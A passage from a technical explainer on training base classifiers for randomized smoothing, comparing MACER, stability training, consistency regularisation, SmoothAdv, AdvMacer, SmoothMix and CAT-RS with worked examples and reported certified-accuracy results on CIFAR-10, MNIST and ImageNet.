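7. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the result.

With one noisy copy and λ = 0, this loss is the same as Gaussian training. When there are several copies, the cross-entropy term averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm, so it has the weakness described earlier, that a copy contributes almost no gradient if the model gives the correct class almost no probability on it.

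The penalties are divided by the size of the whole batch, and an untrained network classifies few images correctly. Cross-entropy therefore dominates early training, and the penalty gains influence as accuracy rises. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Zhai and colleagues delayed the penalty further by keeping λ at zero until the first learning-rate cut. A plausible reason is that the network needs longer to learn the classes under such heavy noise.

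### Why misclassified inputs have no margin term

The smoothing theorem certifies wrong predictions as well as right ones, so a loss that rewards every large radius also rewards stable mistakes. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried such a loss in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, subtracting a multiple of (Φ⁻¹(top probability) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up probability)) from cross-entropy on noisy inputs, whichever class was on top. Training was unstable and could settle in bad local minima, especially when the radius term had a large weight. They explain that this term does not depend on the label, so a classifier that is consistently and confidently wrong can have a low loss.

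Another option would be to keep the correct class in the formula and let ξ go negative when the input is misclassified. The penalty would then push in the right direction, but Φ⁻¹ is steep near zero. Its slope at z_y = 0.001 is 297, as large as at 0.999, so the most badly misclassified inputs could dominate a batch. MACER's correctness test excludes these inputs. The proof of bounded slopes depends on this test because it assumes that the correct class has the highest score.

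The test also makes the loss jump. At σ = 0.25 and λ = 12, the penalty goes from zero to 12 when the correct class overtakes its rival. A narrowly misclassified input has a loss of about 0.69, which is lower than the loss of any correct input with a radius below 0.94. Gradient descent does not respond to the jump because it follows the slope of the loss, which leads towards the correct class on both sides. But the loss is a poor measure of progress, because classifying more images correctly can raise it.

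### Which inputs the penalty favours

Suppose σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8, and the average probabilities are 0.80 for the correct class and 0.10 for the runner-up. For simplicity, both terms of the loss use these probabilities. The lead ξ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and the radius is 0.125 × 2.12, or about 0.27. Cross-entropy is 0.22 and the penalty is 1.5 × (8 − 2.12), or about 8.8.

The gradients matter more than these values. Raising z_y lowers cross-entropy at a rate of 1/z_y, which is 1.25 here, and lowers the penalty at a rate of 5.4, which is 1.5 times the slope of Φ⁻¹. At z_y = 0.99, the rates are about 1.0 for cross-entropy and 56 for the penalty. The penalty's gradient with respect to z_y is therefore largest on inputs that the network already classifies with confidence.

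However, a network changes its probabilities by changing its scores, and a probability close to 1 barely changes when the score rises. The last two columns of this table therefore give the gradient with respect to the correct class's score. They assume β = 1 and the same probability on every copy, and they include only the part of the penalty that acts through z_y.

| z_y | Cross-entropy, per unit of probability | Penalty, per unit of probability | Cross-entropy, per unit of score | Penalty, per unit of score |
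|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 56 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 445 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

As the probability of the correct class rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score becomes 500 times smaller, while the penalty's gradient only halves. Once the network classifies an input reliably under noise, nearly all further training on that input therefore comes from the penalty. Inputs that the network still misclassifies are trained by cross-entropy alone.

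This emphasis matches the way the certified radius grows, which is fastest when noisy accuracy is close to 1. Sun and colleagues point out that an input with noisy accuracy below one half adds nothing to the average certified radius, so gradient descent on that average would never improve the input's accuracy. Only MACER's cross-entropy term prevents this, and its share of the total gradient shrinks as λ grows.

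### A target beyond the sampling limit

Setting γ = 8 puts the target radius at 4σ, just above the limit of about 3.8σ for certification with 100,000 samples. A penalty computed from the certified radius would therefore be positive for every test input. A lower target would remove the incentive to reach some radii that certification can still measure, and in the sweeps of Zhai and colleagues, small values of γ did reduce certified accuracy at large radii.

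During training, however, the penalty depends on a rough estimate from 16 copies, which often exceeds the target. A lead of 8 requires an average probability of roughly 0.9999 or more. With β = 16 and two classes, a score lead of 0.65 on every copy is enough to reach that average. An input with a noisy accuracy of 0.99 has a true radius of about 2.3σ. The model classifies all 16 copies of it correctly in 85% of training steps, and if they are clearly right, the penalty in those steps is zero. If one copy is clearly wrong, the average falls to 15/16 and the penalty rises to about 7.4.

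The hinge therefore switches on and off for such inputs from step to step, and acts on them less often than would be expected from a target of 4σ. The estimate is even cruder with only two copies per image, as on ImageNet. If an input has a noisy accuracy of 0.9, the model classifies both copies correctly 81% of the time.

Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, avoid sampling during training. They treat the noise inside the network as Gaussian and track its mean and covariance from layer to layer. Keeping every correlation between pixels would be unaffordable, so they replace correlated pixels with independent ones whose covariance is large enough to bound the original. At the last layer, the probability that the correct class beats its closest rival is

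p = Φ(mean lead in score / standard deviation of the lead)

In the one-sided formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p), the two normal functions cancel. The radius becomes σ times the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margin under noise, so there is no steep slope to control. Training this way is about five times as fast as MACER on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet, with slightly lower accuracy. The approximation works for networks of moderate depth. It affects only training, so an error in it can make the classifier worse but can't produce a false certificate.

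*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) proposes AdvMacer, which applies the penalty at an adversarial point near the image. Each training step first searches for the nearby point where the averaged probabilities have the highest cross-entropy, then computes both terms of the MACER loss there. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to classify that point correctly, whereas AdvMacer also trains it to have a large radius there, which should move the decision boundary further from the original image. If the network misclassifies the adversarial point, the penalty is zero and only the cross-entropy term applies until the error is corrected. The search makes each step slower, but AdvMacer needs only a third as many passes through the data as MACER.

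### A margin term without a hinge

After the direct reward for the radius had failed, Feng and colleagues settled on a simpler term. Their loss is

loss = cross-entropy on noisy inputs + λ · ln z_r

where z_r is again the highest average probability among the wrong classes. Lowering z_r makes the logarithm more negative and so reduces the loss. With λ = 0.1, the added term is −0.23 when z_r is 0.1 and −0.46 when z_r is 0.01.

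The term applies whether or not the smoothed classifier is correct, because z_r excludes the correct class by definition. When the classifier is right, z_r belongs to the runner-up, and lowering it enlarges the radius. If the classifier is wrong, z_r belongs to the predicted class, so lowering it helps correct the prediction. Misclassified inputs, which MACER's penalty ignores, therefore still receive a margin gradient.

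Feng and colleagues relate their term to large-margin training through an inequality. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never below 2.5, so the certified radius is at least 1.25σ times the difference between the two leading probabilities. With a single noisy copy per image, the connection is exact. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so the loss can be rewritten as

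loss = (1 − λ) · cross-entropy − λ · (u_y − u_r)

which is cross-entropy minus a reward for the margin on the noisy copy. This was their setting on ImageNet, with λ at 0.05 or 0.1.

The reward has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it by scaling up all the scores, which leaves the certified radius unchanged. Only weight decay (a penalty on large weights) limits this. In MACER, scaling up the scores improves the loss by a limited amount, because an average probability cannot exceed 1 and the hinge penalty is zero once the radius reaches the target.

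Feng and colleagues tested the hinge term on CIFAR-10. They computed cross-entropy on one noisy copy of each image and the hinge term on eight, so the hinge term was the only difference from Gaussian training. At σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, clean accuracy rose from 65% to 67% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23% to 30%. At σ = 1.0 with the same λ, clean accuracy rose from 47% to 49% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 stayed at 22%.

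On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, setting λ = 0.05 raised clean accuracy from 67% to 70% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 57%. Some of this gain may come from other changes in training. The baseline figures match those of the networks Cohen and colleagues published, but Feng and colleagues trained their networks with label smoothing, which softens the target labels, and for 50 passes through the data instead of 90.

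MACER and the loss of Feng and colleagues reward a low probability for the runner-up, but the standard one-sided certificate uses only the probability of the top class. In the earlier example, with 0.80 for the correct class and 0.10 for the runner-up, the two-sided radius is 0.27 and the one-sided radius is 0.21. Moving 0.02 of probability from the runner-up to a third class raises the two-sided radius to 0.28 but leaves the one-sided radius unchanged. Delattre and colleagues note that the two-sided form helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes.

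Feng and colleagues therefore also changed the certification procedure. Theirs divides the permitted error between a lower limit on the top class and an upper limit on the others, tries several divisions, and reports the largest radius. It certified more inputs than the standard procedure at every radius, with the biggest gains at high σ. However, choosing the largest of several radii after seeing the votes normally requires a statistical correction. Their procedure omits it, so the stated confidence of 99.9% may be slightly too high.

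## Penalties on disagreement between noisy copies

MACER estimates the certified radius and penalises the network when the radius falls below a target. A simpler approach penalises the network when noise changes its predictions, without including the radius in the loss.

### Stability training

Stability training began as a way to help image classifiers cope with noisy images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used it to train base classifiers for smoothing. Write π(x) for the class probabilities that the network gives on input x. For an image x and one noisy copy x + δ, the loss is

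loss = CE(x, y) + λ · [−Σ_c π_c(x) · ln π_c(x + δ)]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The bracketed term is the cross-entropy on the noisy copy, with the clean prediction in place of the label, so the true label affects this term only through the clean prediction. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image. The bracketed term is 0.33 if the network also gives that class 0.9 on the noisy copy, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5.

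Li and colleagues did this work before Cohen and colleagues proved the tight radius. Li's certificate is smaller, at about 1.03σ instead of 1.28σ for vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. It grows as the two leading vote shares move apart, so Li and colleagues reasoned that a network with better accuracy under noise would have a larger certificate. They did not claim that stability training protects a network by itself, and a model without added noise at test time was vulnerable to their attacks.

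Li and colleagues' classifier had a certified accuracy of 65.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 and a clean accuracy of 80.5%. A cascade of networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to optimise a provable bound had a certified accuracy of 58.7% and a clean accuracy of 68.8%. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the cascade had the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% compared with 69.0%, but its clean accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 98.9% for Li and colleagues' classifier. When Li and colleagues removed the stability term, certified accuracy fell considerably.

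The stability term does not contain the label, so it suits training on unlabelled images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and applied stability training to the whole set. The extra images raised certified accuracy by 5 points over stability training on CIFAR-10 alone.

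Yang and colleagues also combined stability training with extra data. They used uniform noise and measured distance as the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so their radii are not comparable with Euclidean ones. Their certified accuracies were:

| Dataset and training | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noisy inputs only | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| ImageNet, stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |
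| CIFAR-10, noisy inputs only | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, stability training and unlabelled images | 74% | 63% | 48% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, stability training and pre-training on ImageNet | 74% | 62% | 48% | 33% |

On CIFAR-10, the stability term helped mainly at large radii, while the extra data raised accuracy at small ones.

With Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance, the benefit is less certain. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tried five values of λ at each noise level on CIFAR-10. Even the best gave a slightly lower average certified radius than Gaussian training. They attribute this to stability training requiring the network to also perform well on clean images, although smoothing uses only noisy ones. The coarse grid may also be a cause, because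 training failed at every noise level for the three largest values, and an untested value might have worked better.

### Consistency regularisation

Jeong and Shin's own loss drops the clean image and compares the noisy copies with their average. Write π̄ for the mean of the network's class probabilities over m noisy copies of an image. The loss is

loss = (1/m) · Σᵢ [CE(x + δᵢ, y) + λ · KL(π̄ ‖ π(x + δᵢ))] + η · H(π̄)

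KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c π̄_c · ln(π̄_c / π_c(x + δᵢ)), which is zero only if the copy's prediction equals the mean. With a single copy, the mean is the prediction itself, so the divergence is always zero. H is the entropy, −Σ_c π̄_c · ln π̄_c, which is zero if one class has all the probability and largest if all classes are equally probable. Jeong and Shin normally use two copies and η = 0.5, and adjust only λ.

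Each term prevents a different failure:

- Noisy cross-entropy ties the predictions to the true label, without which the copies could agree on any class.
- The divergence stops predictions from varying with the noise.
- The entropy term stops the network from reaching agreement by giving every class nearly the same probability on every copy.

If η equals λ, the last two terms combine into the cross-entropy of each noisy prediction against the mean. An earlier version by Jeong and Shin used this combined term with a single weight.

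Like Zhai and colleagues, they use cross-entropy to penalize misclassification. To enlarge the radius of correct predictions, they train the network toward an output that does not change with the noise. A constant output is sufficient because every vote then goes to the same class, which gives the largest radius that sampling can certify. The loss therefore does not need to estimate the radius.

Jeong and Shin object that a direct penalty on the radius has to replace votes with average probabilities, and so trains the network to be more confident than certification requires. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy. That class wins every vote, but the soft radius computed from these probabilities is only 0.25σ. The sharper softmax in MACER, with β = 16, raises the soft radius to about 3σ, which is still below the target of 4σ. MACER therefore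 keeps training for more confidence on an input that already has the largest radius that sampling can certify, whereas the divergence between predictions on the noisy copies is already zero.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers (2020) pointed out that two networks can have different consistency penalties but the same share of votes. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.9 on one copy and 0.6 on the other, both votes are correct, but the average divergence is 0.07. The loss therefore penalizes some disagreements that do not affect the certificate.

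### What agreement does for the radius

Suppose there are two classes, and compare a network that gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on two noisy copies with one that gives 0.7 on both. The mean is 0.7 in each case. For the first network, the divergences from the mean are

- for the copy with 0.9: 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154
- for the copy with 0.5: 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082

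The average is 0.12, while the second network's divergence is zero. With λ = 10 and η = 0.5, the losses are:

| Probabilities of the correct class | Noisy cross-entropy | 10 × divergence | 0.5 × entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

Cross-entropy alone already prefers the second network, but only by 0.04. The divergence increases this preference nearly thirtyfold.

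The second network is also safer under noise because its probabilities are well above one half on both copies, while the first network is close to misclassifying one of them. For small disagreements, the divergence is roughly the variance of the probability divided by 2μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean probability, so the penalty mainly reduces variance.

A lower variance guarantees a larger radius when the mean is above one half. Let s be the standard deviation of the correct class's probability over the noise. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, limits the share of noisy copies on which this probability is one half or less:

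share ≤ s² / (s² + (μ − ½)²)

When the average probability of the correct class is μ = 0.7 and s = 0.2, the limit is 0.5, which is too high to guarantee a positive radius. With the same μ, reducing s to 0.05 lowers the limit to 0.059, so noisy accuracy is at least 0.94 and the radius is at least 1.56σ. At s = 0.02, the radius is at least 2.33σ.

### Agreement on a wrong class

By the same inequality, lower variance makes a wrong prediction more stable when the mean is below one half. With two classes, μ = 0.4 and s = 0.05, at least 80% of the votes go to the wrong class, so the smoothed classifier's wrong prediction has a certified radius of at least 0.84σ.

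The penalty permits noisy copies to agree on a wrong class because of a substitution in Jeong and Shin's derivation. They replace the share of predictions that are correct but have too small a radius with a larger quantity, the share of all predictions with too small a radius. Training can reduce this larger share by making wrong predictions more stable under noise. MACER avoids this by applying its penalty only to correctly classified inputs. In the consistency loss, only the cross-entropy on noisy copies can correct a stable error.

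The entropy term works against such a correction. Suppose there are two classes and both copies give the correct one a probability of 0.1. The divergence is then zero, and raising that probability at first increases the entropy, which the loss penalizes. At η = 0.5 this has little effect, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score is nine times as large as that of the entropy term. At η = 10 the entropy term's gradient would be about twice as large as that of cross-entropy, and training would make the model more confident in the wrong class.

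Too large a penalty weight λ can ruin a classifier. In Jeong and Shin's supplement, stability training on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and λ of 5 or more gives a certified accuracy of 10.7% at every radius from 0 to 0.75. The average certified radius is 0.102, which is 10.7% of the maximum of about 0.95, so every correctly classified input has nearly the largest possible radius. This would happen if the classifier gave almost every image the same class.

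Consistency regularisation tolerates larger weights but eventually fails in a similar way. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, clean accuracy falls slowly from 96.3% without the penalty to 93.0% at λ = 20, then drops to 73.2% at λ = 25 and 15.2% at λ = 50.

The evidence for the entropy term is mixed. Jeong and Shin report that without it, large values of λ often push predictions too close to uniform. But in the same MNIST experiments, including the term raised the average certified radius only from 1.729 to 1.740 at λ = 5, and from 1.713 to 1.720 at λ = 20. At λ = 50, clean accuracy was 93.4% without the term and 15.2% with it. A plausible reason is that when agreement dominates the loss, the entropy term makes the loss lower for confidently predicting one fixed class than for predicting the correct class with low confidence.

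### Results and training cost

Jeong and Shin compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 as the base classifier. Their baselines included the adversarial training of smoothed classifiers by Salman and colleagues, with the best settings from a search over hundreds of models. Each cell gives the average certified radius, followed by clean accuracy:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
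| Gaussian training | 0.424, 76.6% | 0.525, 65.7% | 0.542, 47.2% |
| Stability training | 0.421, 72.3% | 0.521, 60.6% | 0.526, 43.5% |
| MACER | 0.531, 79.5% | 0.691, 64.2% | 0.744, 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 0.544, 73.4% | 0.717, 53.1% | 0.785, 45.6% |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.552, 75.8% | 0.720, 64.3% | 0.756, 46.3% |

Consistency regularisation used λ = 20 at the lowest noise level and λ = 10 at the others. At σ = 0.5, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.0% to 36.2% compared with Gaussian training, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. It matched adversarial training on average certified radius, and its clean accuracy was 11 points higher.

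At σ = 1.0, adversarial training had the larger average radius. Adding the consistency penalty to adversarial training increased the radius from 0.785 to 0.816 but lowered clean accuracy from 45.6% to 41.7%.

Another NeurIPS reviewer criticised the submitted version for lower clean accuracy than MACER and for reporting only single runs. In the published results, clean accuracy is lower than MACER's only at σ = 0.25. The supplement adds five runs per method on MNIST, where the penalty increased the average certified radius of Gaussian training by 0.02 to 0.12, with standard deviations of about 0.002 or less. The CIFAR-10 figures still come from single runs, so a difference as small as 0.720 versus 0.717 is not enough to rank the methods.

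The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50, λ = 5 and 500 test images. At σ = 0.5, adding the penalty to Gaussian training raised the average certified radius from 0.733 to 0.822, close to the 0.825 reached by adversarial training, and lowered clean accuracy from 57% to 55%. At σ = 1.0, where Jeong and Shin lowered η to 0.1, the average radius rose from 0.875 to 0.982 and clean accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. Adversarial training reached a radius of 1.040 with a clean accuracy of 40%.

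The main advantage of consistency regularisation over adversarial training is its cost. On one graphics processor, training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 took:

| Training | Hours | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 4.6 | 2.9 GB |
| Consistency regularisation | 8.7 | 2.9 GB |
| MACER | 14.1 | 9.4 GB |
| Adversarial training | 23.1 | 3.0 GB |

The second noisy copy accounts for nearly all the extra time over Gaussian training. Adding more copies improves certified robustness only slightly. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, going from two copies to eight raised the average certified radius from 1.740 to 1.762. The same λ also worked on other networks. With λ = 10 and σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the average radius from 0.524 to 0.686 on the much smaller ResNet-20, and from 0.494 to 0.661 on DenseNet-40, which has a different design.

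## Training on the hardest noise

Several training methods use gradient steps to search for errors that random noise rarely exposes. SmoothAdv, AdvMacer and SmoothMix move the image to where the smoothed classifier does badly. CAT-RS, introduced by Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, keeps the image fixed and adjusts the noise.

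### SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Its search uses average probabilities in place of votes, as MACER does:

x̂ = the point x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that maximises −ln E[π_y(x′ + δ)], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here π_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and ε is the attack radius, the farthest the search may move the image.

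The attack has to average the correct-class probabilities before taking the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that maximise the average cross-entropy of the noisy copies, E[−ln π_y(x′ + δ)], and found them ineffective. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies. The network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 at one candidate point, and 0.3 and 0.3 at a second. Average cross-entropy is higher at the first point, 3.51 compared with 1.20, because the copy with probability 0.001 dominates the average. But the second point is the stronger attack, because the network misclassifies both copies there and only one at the first. The SmoothAdv objective is correctly higher at the second point, 1.20 compared with 0.80.

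One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors for each image, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Average the correct class's probability over the m noisy copies, and compute the gradient of the negative logarithm of this average with respect to the image.
3. Move the image a short distance along the gradient. If it is now further than ε from the original, pull it back to distance ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times with the same noise vectors.
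5. Add the same noise vectors to the final point x̂ and train on these copies with ordinary cross-entropy against the original label.

With few noise vectors, the gradient in step 2 is biased. Salman and colleagues also tried an unbiased estimate that needs only the network's outputs, but it produced weak attacks, probably because it varies too much from sample to sample.

Moving the image makes errors more common. A shift of length ε can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by up to ε/σ. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.0, noisy accuracy can therefore fall from 0.99 at the original image to as low as 0.63 at the shifted point. The network can then learn from errors on up to 37% of the noisy copies, compared with 1% at the original image.

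On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. The gains continued at larger radii:

| Dataset and training | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Gaussian training | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 56% | 45% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian training | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 58% | 38% | 18% |

Each figure comes from the best model at that radius. For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues chose from 640 combinations of settings. This favours SmoothAdv, but selecting a model that scored well by chance could not produce a 15-point gain on 10,000 test images. The ImageNet figures are less precise because they come from 500 images, so 7 points correspond to 35 images.

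The search has to target the smoothed classifier. When Salman and colleagues used ordinary attacks on the base classifier during training and smoothed it afterwards, certified accuracy was noticeably lower at every radius. They also found that a larger ε raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers it at small ones.

### AdvMacer

AdvMacer, by Liu and colleagues, runs the same search but trains with the MACER loss at x̂:

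loss = −ln z_y(x̂) + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − ξ(x̂)) · 1{z_y(x̂) > z_r(x̂)}

As in MACER, z_y and z_r are the average probabilities of the correct class and the most probable wrong class, and ξ is how far z_y exceeds z_r on the inverse-normal scale. The hinge penalty reuses the probabilities computed for the cross-entropy term, so AdvMacer takes as long to train as SmoothAdv.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives the average certified radius, followed by clean accuracy:

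| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | 0.518, 79.4% | 0.682, 63.4% | 0.768, 42.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.541, 74.2% | 0.735, 56.4% | 0.758, 45.8% |
| AdvMacer | 0.554, 76.0% | 0.742, 58.4% | 0.794, 47.6% |

AdvMacer took 15.5 hours to train at the two lower noise levels and 8 hours at σ = 1.0, compared with 32.8 hours for MACER. On ImageNet, its average certified radius was 0.018 to 0.036 higher than SmoothAdv's, and training took 48 hours, compared with 70 for MACER.

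The improvement over SmoothAdv is small, but it appears in both clean accuracy and radius at every noise level on both datasets. The gain of 0.007 in average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.0145 when Jeong, Kim and Shin trained SmoothAdv five times at this noise level.

### SmoothMix

SmoothAdv gives the moved image its original label, which is reasonable only if the move is small. After a longer move, the image may look like another class or no recognizable class. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) lets the search go further and trains the network to be less confident in that direction.

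They found that smoothed classifiers are often overconfident near the images they classify. For a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, the correct class received an average of 66% of the votes on test images. At adversarial points up to 4.0 away, the correct class received 11% and the strongest wrong class 79%, so the classifier was more confident in the wrong class at these points than in the correct class on real images.

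An overconfident point limits the radius of its neighbours because the certified balls of two inputs with different predictions cannot overlap. Suppose σ = 0.5 and a wrong class gets 99% of the votes at a point 2.0 away from the image. That point has a certified radius of 1.16, so the image's radius can be at most 0.84. If the wrong class got only 60% of the votes, the point's radius would be 0.13 and the image's limit would rise to 1.87.

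To find such points, SmoothMix takes T gradient steps of fixed length α on the SmoothAdv objective, without pulling the point back. Jeong and colleagues call the search unrestricted, but it can't go further than αT, which is 8σ in their main experiments. The training step then picks a random point on the line between the image x and the final point x̃, and mixes the labels in the same proportion:

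x_mix = (1 − t) · x + t · x̃

y_mix = (1 − t) · π̄(x) + t · (1/C, …, 1/C)

The mixing ratio t is drawn uniformly between 0 and ½, π̄(x) is the network's average prediction over the noisy copies of x, and C is the number of classes. As t increases, the label moves from the network's average prediction towards equal probability for every class. If there are ten classes and the average prediction gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, that class's probability in the label is 0.74 at t = 0.2 and 0.50 at t = 0.5.

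Jeong and colleagues stop at the halfway point because x̃ sometimes still shows an object of the original class, and a uniform label would then be harmful. The halfway point is at most 4σ from the image, close to the 3.8σ limit on what sampling can certify. Mixing in equal probabilities never changes which class is most probable, so over this whole distance the label favours the class the network predicts for x. If that prediction is wrong, only the ordinary cross-entropy term can correct it.

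The complete loss is

loss = CE(x + δ, y) + η · CE(x_mix + δ, y_mix)

averaged over the noise, with η = 5 on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, this raised the average certified radius from 0.424 to 0.553 compared with Gaussian training, and clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 76.6% to 77.1%.

An optional version replaces x with the point the search reaches after its first step and keeps the original label. This adds the effect of SmoothAdv without a second search. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised the average certified radius from 0.715 to 0.737 but lowered clean accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%.

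Jeong and colleagues tested the long search on MNIST at σ = 1.0. Limiting the distance to between 2 and 8 made the results worse, although they were still better than those from Gaussian training. The search can be crude, since a single step of length 8 worked nearly as well as several shorter ones.

### Moving the noise instead of the input

SmoothAdv shifts all the noisy copies of an image by the same vector v, while CAT-RS gives each copy its own shift vᵢ:

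- SmoothAdv: x + v + δᵢ
- CAT-RS: x + vᵢ + δᵢ

A one-dimensional example shows why it matters whether the noisy copies are shifted separately or together. Suppose the base classifier is correct between −1 and 1, the image is at 0, and adding noise gives two copies at −0.8 and 0.8. If the search can move a point by 0.3, separate shifts can push both copies out of the correct region, to −1.1 and 1.1. A shared shift can push out only one, because it moves the other towards the centre.

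With a flat decision boundary, the best shift is the same for every noisy copy, so moving the copies separately gives the same result as moving the input. In general, moving the input raises the error rate to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) + ε/σ), by the argument behind the smoothing theorem. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same expression as a lower limit on the share of copies that have an error within distance ε. With σ = 0.5, ε = 1.0 and a noisy accuracy p_A of 0.99, moving the input produces errors on at most 37% of the copies, while moving each copy separately can produce errors on at least 37%.

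Among four draws, the chance that at least one has an error within reach is therefore at least 84%, compared with a 4% chance that at least one is already an error. At a noisy accuracy of 0.999, these chances are at least 45% and 0.4%. Gradient steps will not find all of these errors, but there are far more within reach than random draws would hit. The required movement is also small compared with the noise vector, which has length about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5.

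### CAT-RS

The search is useful for images that the network already classifies reliably. For other images, some noise may hide so much of the object that the network could label the copy correctly only by memorising the noise. CAT-RS therefore uses noisy accuracy to decide how to train on each image:

1. Draw M noise vectors, normally four, and compute p̂, the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly.
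2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂. If K is zero, set it to one.
3. Sort the M cross-entropies and keep only the K smallest.
4. Move each noise vector by up to ε to make the network's prediction differ as much as possible from a soft label ŷ, and keep the worst result.
5. Add the result of step 4 to the loss only if K = M.

The loss from step 3 is

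L_low = (1/M) · (sum of the K smallest values of CE(x + δᵢ, y))

and the loss from step 4 is

L_high = max over i of [max over ‖δᵢ* − δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of KL(ŷ ‖ π(x + δᵢ*))]

The complete loss is

loss = L_low + λ · 1{K = M} · L_high

The weight λ sets how strongly training favours a larger radius on easy inputs over accuracy elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, Jeong, Kim and Shin used λ = 0.5, 1 and 2 for the low, middle and high noise levels, with ε = 1.0 and four search steps. After the search, they rescale each noise vector to its original mean and standard deviation so it still resembles Gaussian noise.

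The soft label ŷ comes from another network, which they first train with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. Each entry is the fraction of 10,000 noisy copies of the image that this network assigns to that class. If the correct class has a share of 0.95, the divergence reaches zero when the new network also gives it 0.95. With a one-class label, the divergence would keep falling as the new network's confidence in the correct class rose above 0.95.

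Because K is random, the switch between the two cases is not strict. If all four copies are correct, K is always four and L_high applies. If three are correct, K is still four in 32% of cases. Averaging over the noise draws as well gives the chance that L_high applies to an input in any one training step:

| Noisy accuracy | Chance that L_high applies |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
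| 0.2 | 2% |

On ImageNet, an untrained network classifies only about one noisy copy in a thousand correctly, so p̂ is a poor measure of which images are hard. Jeong, Kim and Shin therefore draw K using the soft label's probability for the correct class instead of p̂.

### One easy and one hard input

Suppose there are two classes, M = 4 and λ = 1. An easy input has a soft label of 0.95 for the correct class, and the network gives that class these probabilities before and after the search:

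| Draw | Probability before | Cross-entropy | Probability after | Divergence from ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

All four copies are correct, so K = 4 and L_low is the ordinary average cross-entropy, 0.14. L_high is the largest divergence, 0.33, and the total loss is 0.47. Most of the loss comes from draw 3, which looked safer than draw 4 before the search.

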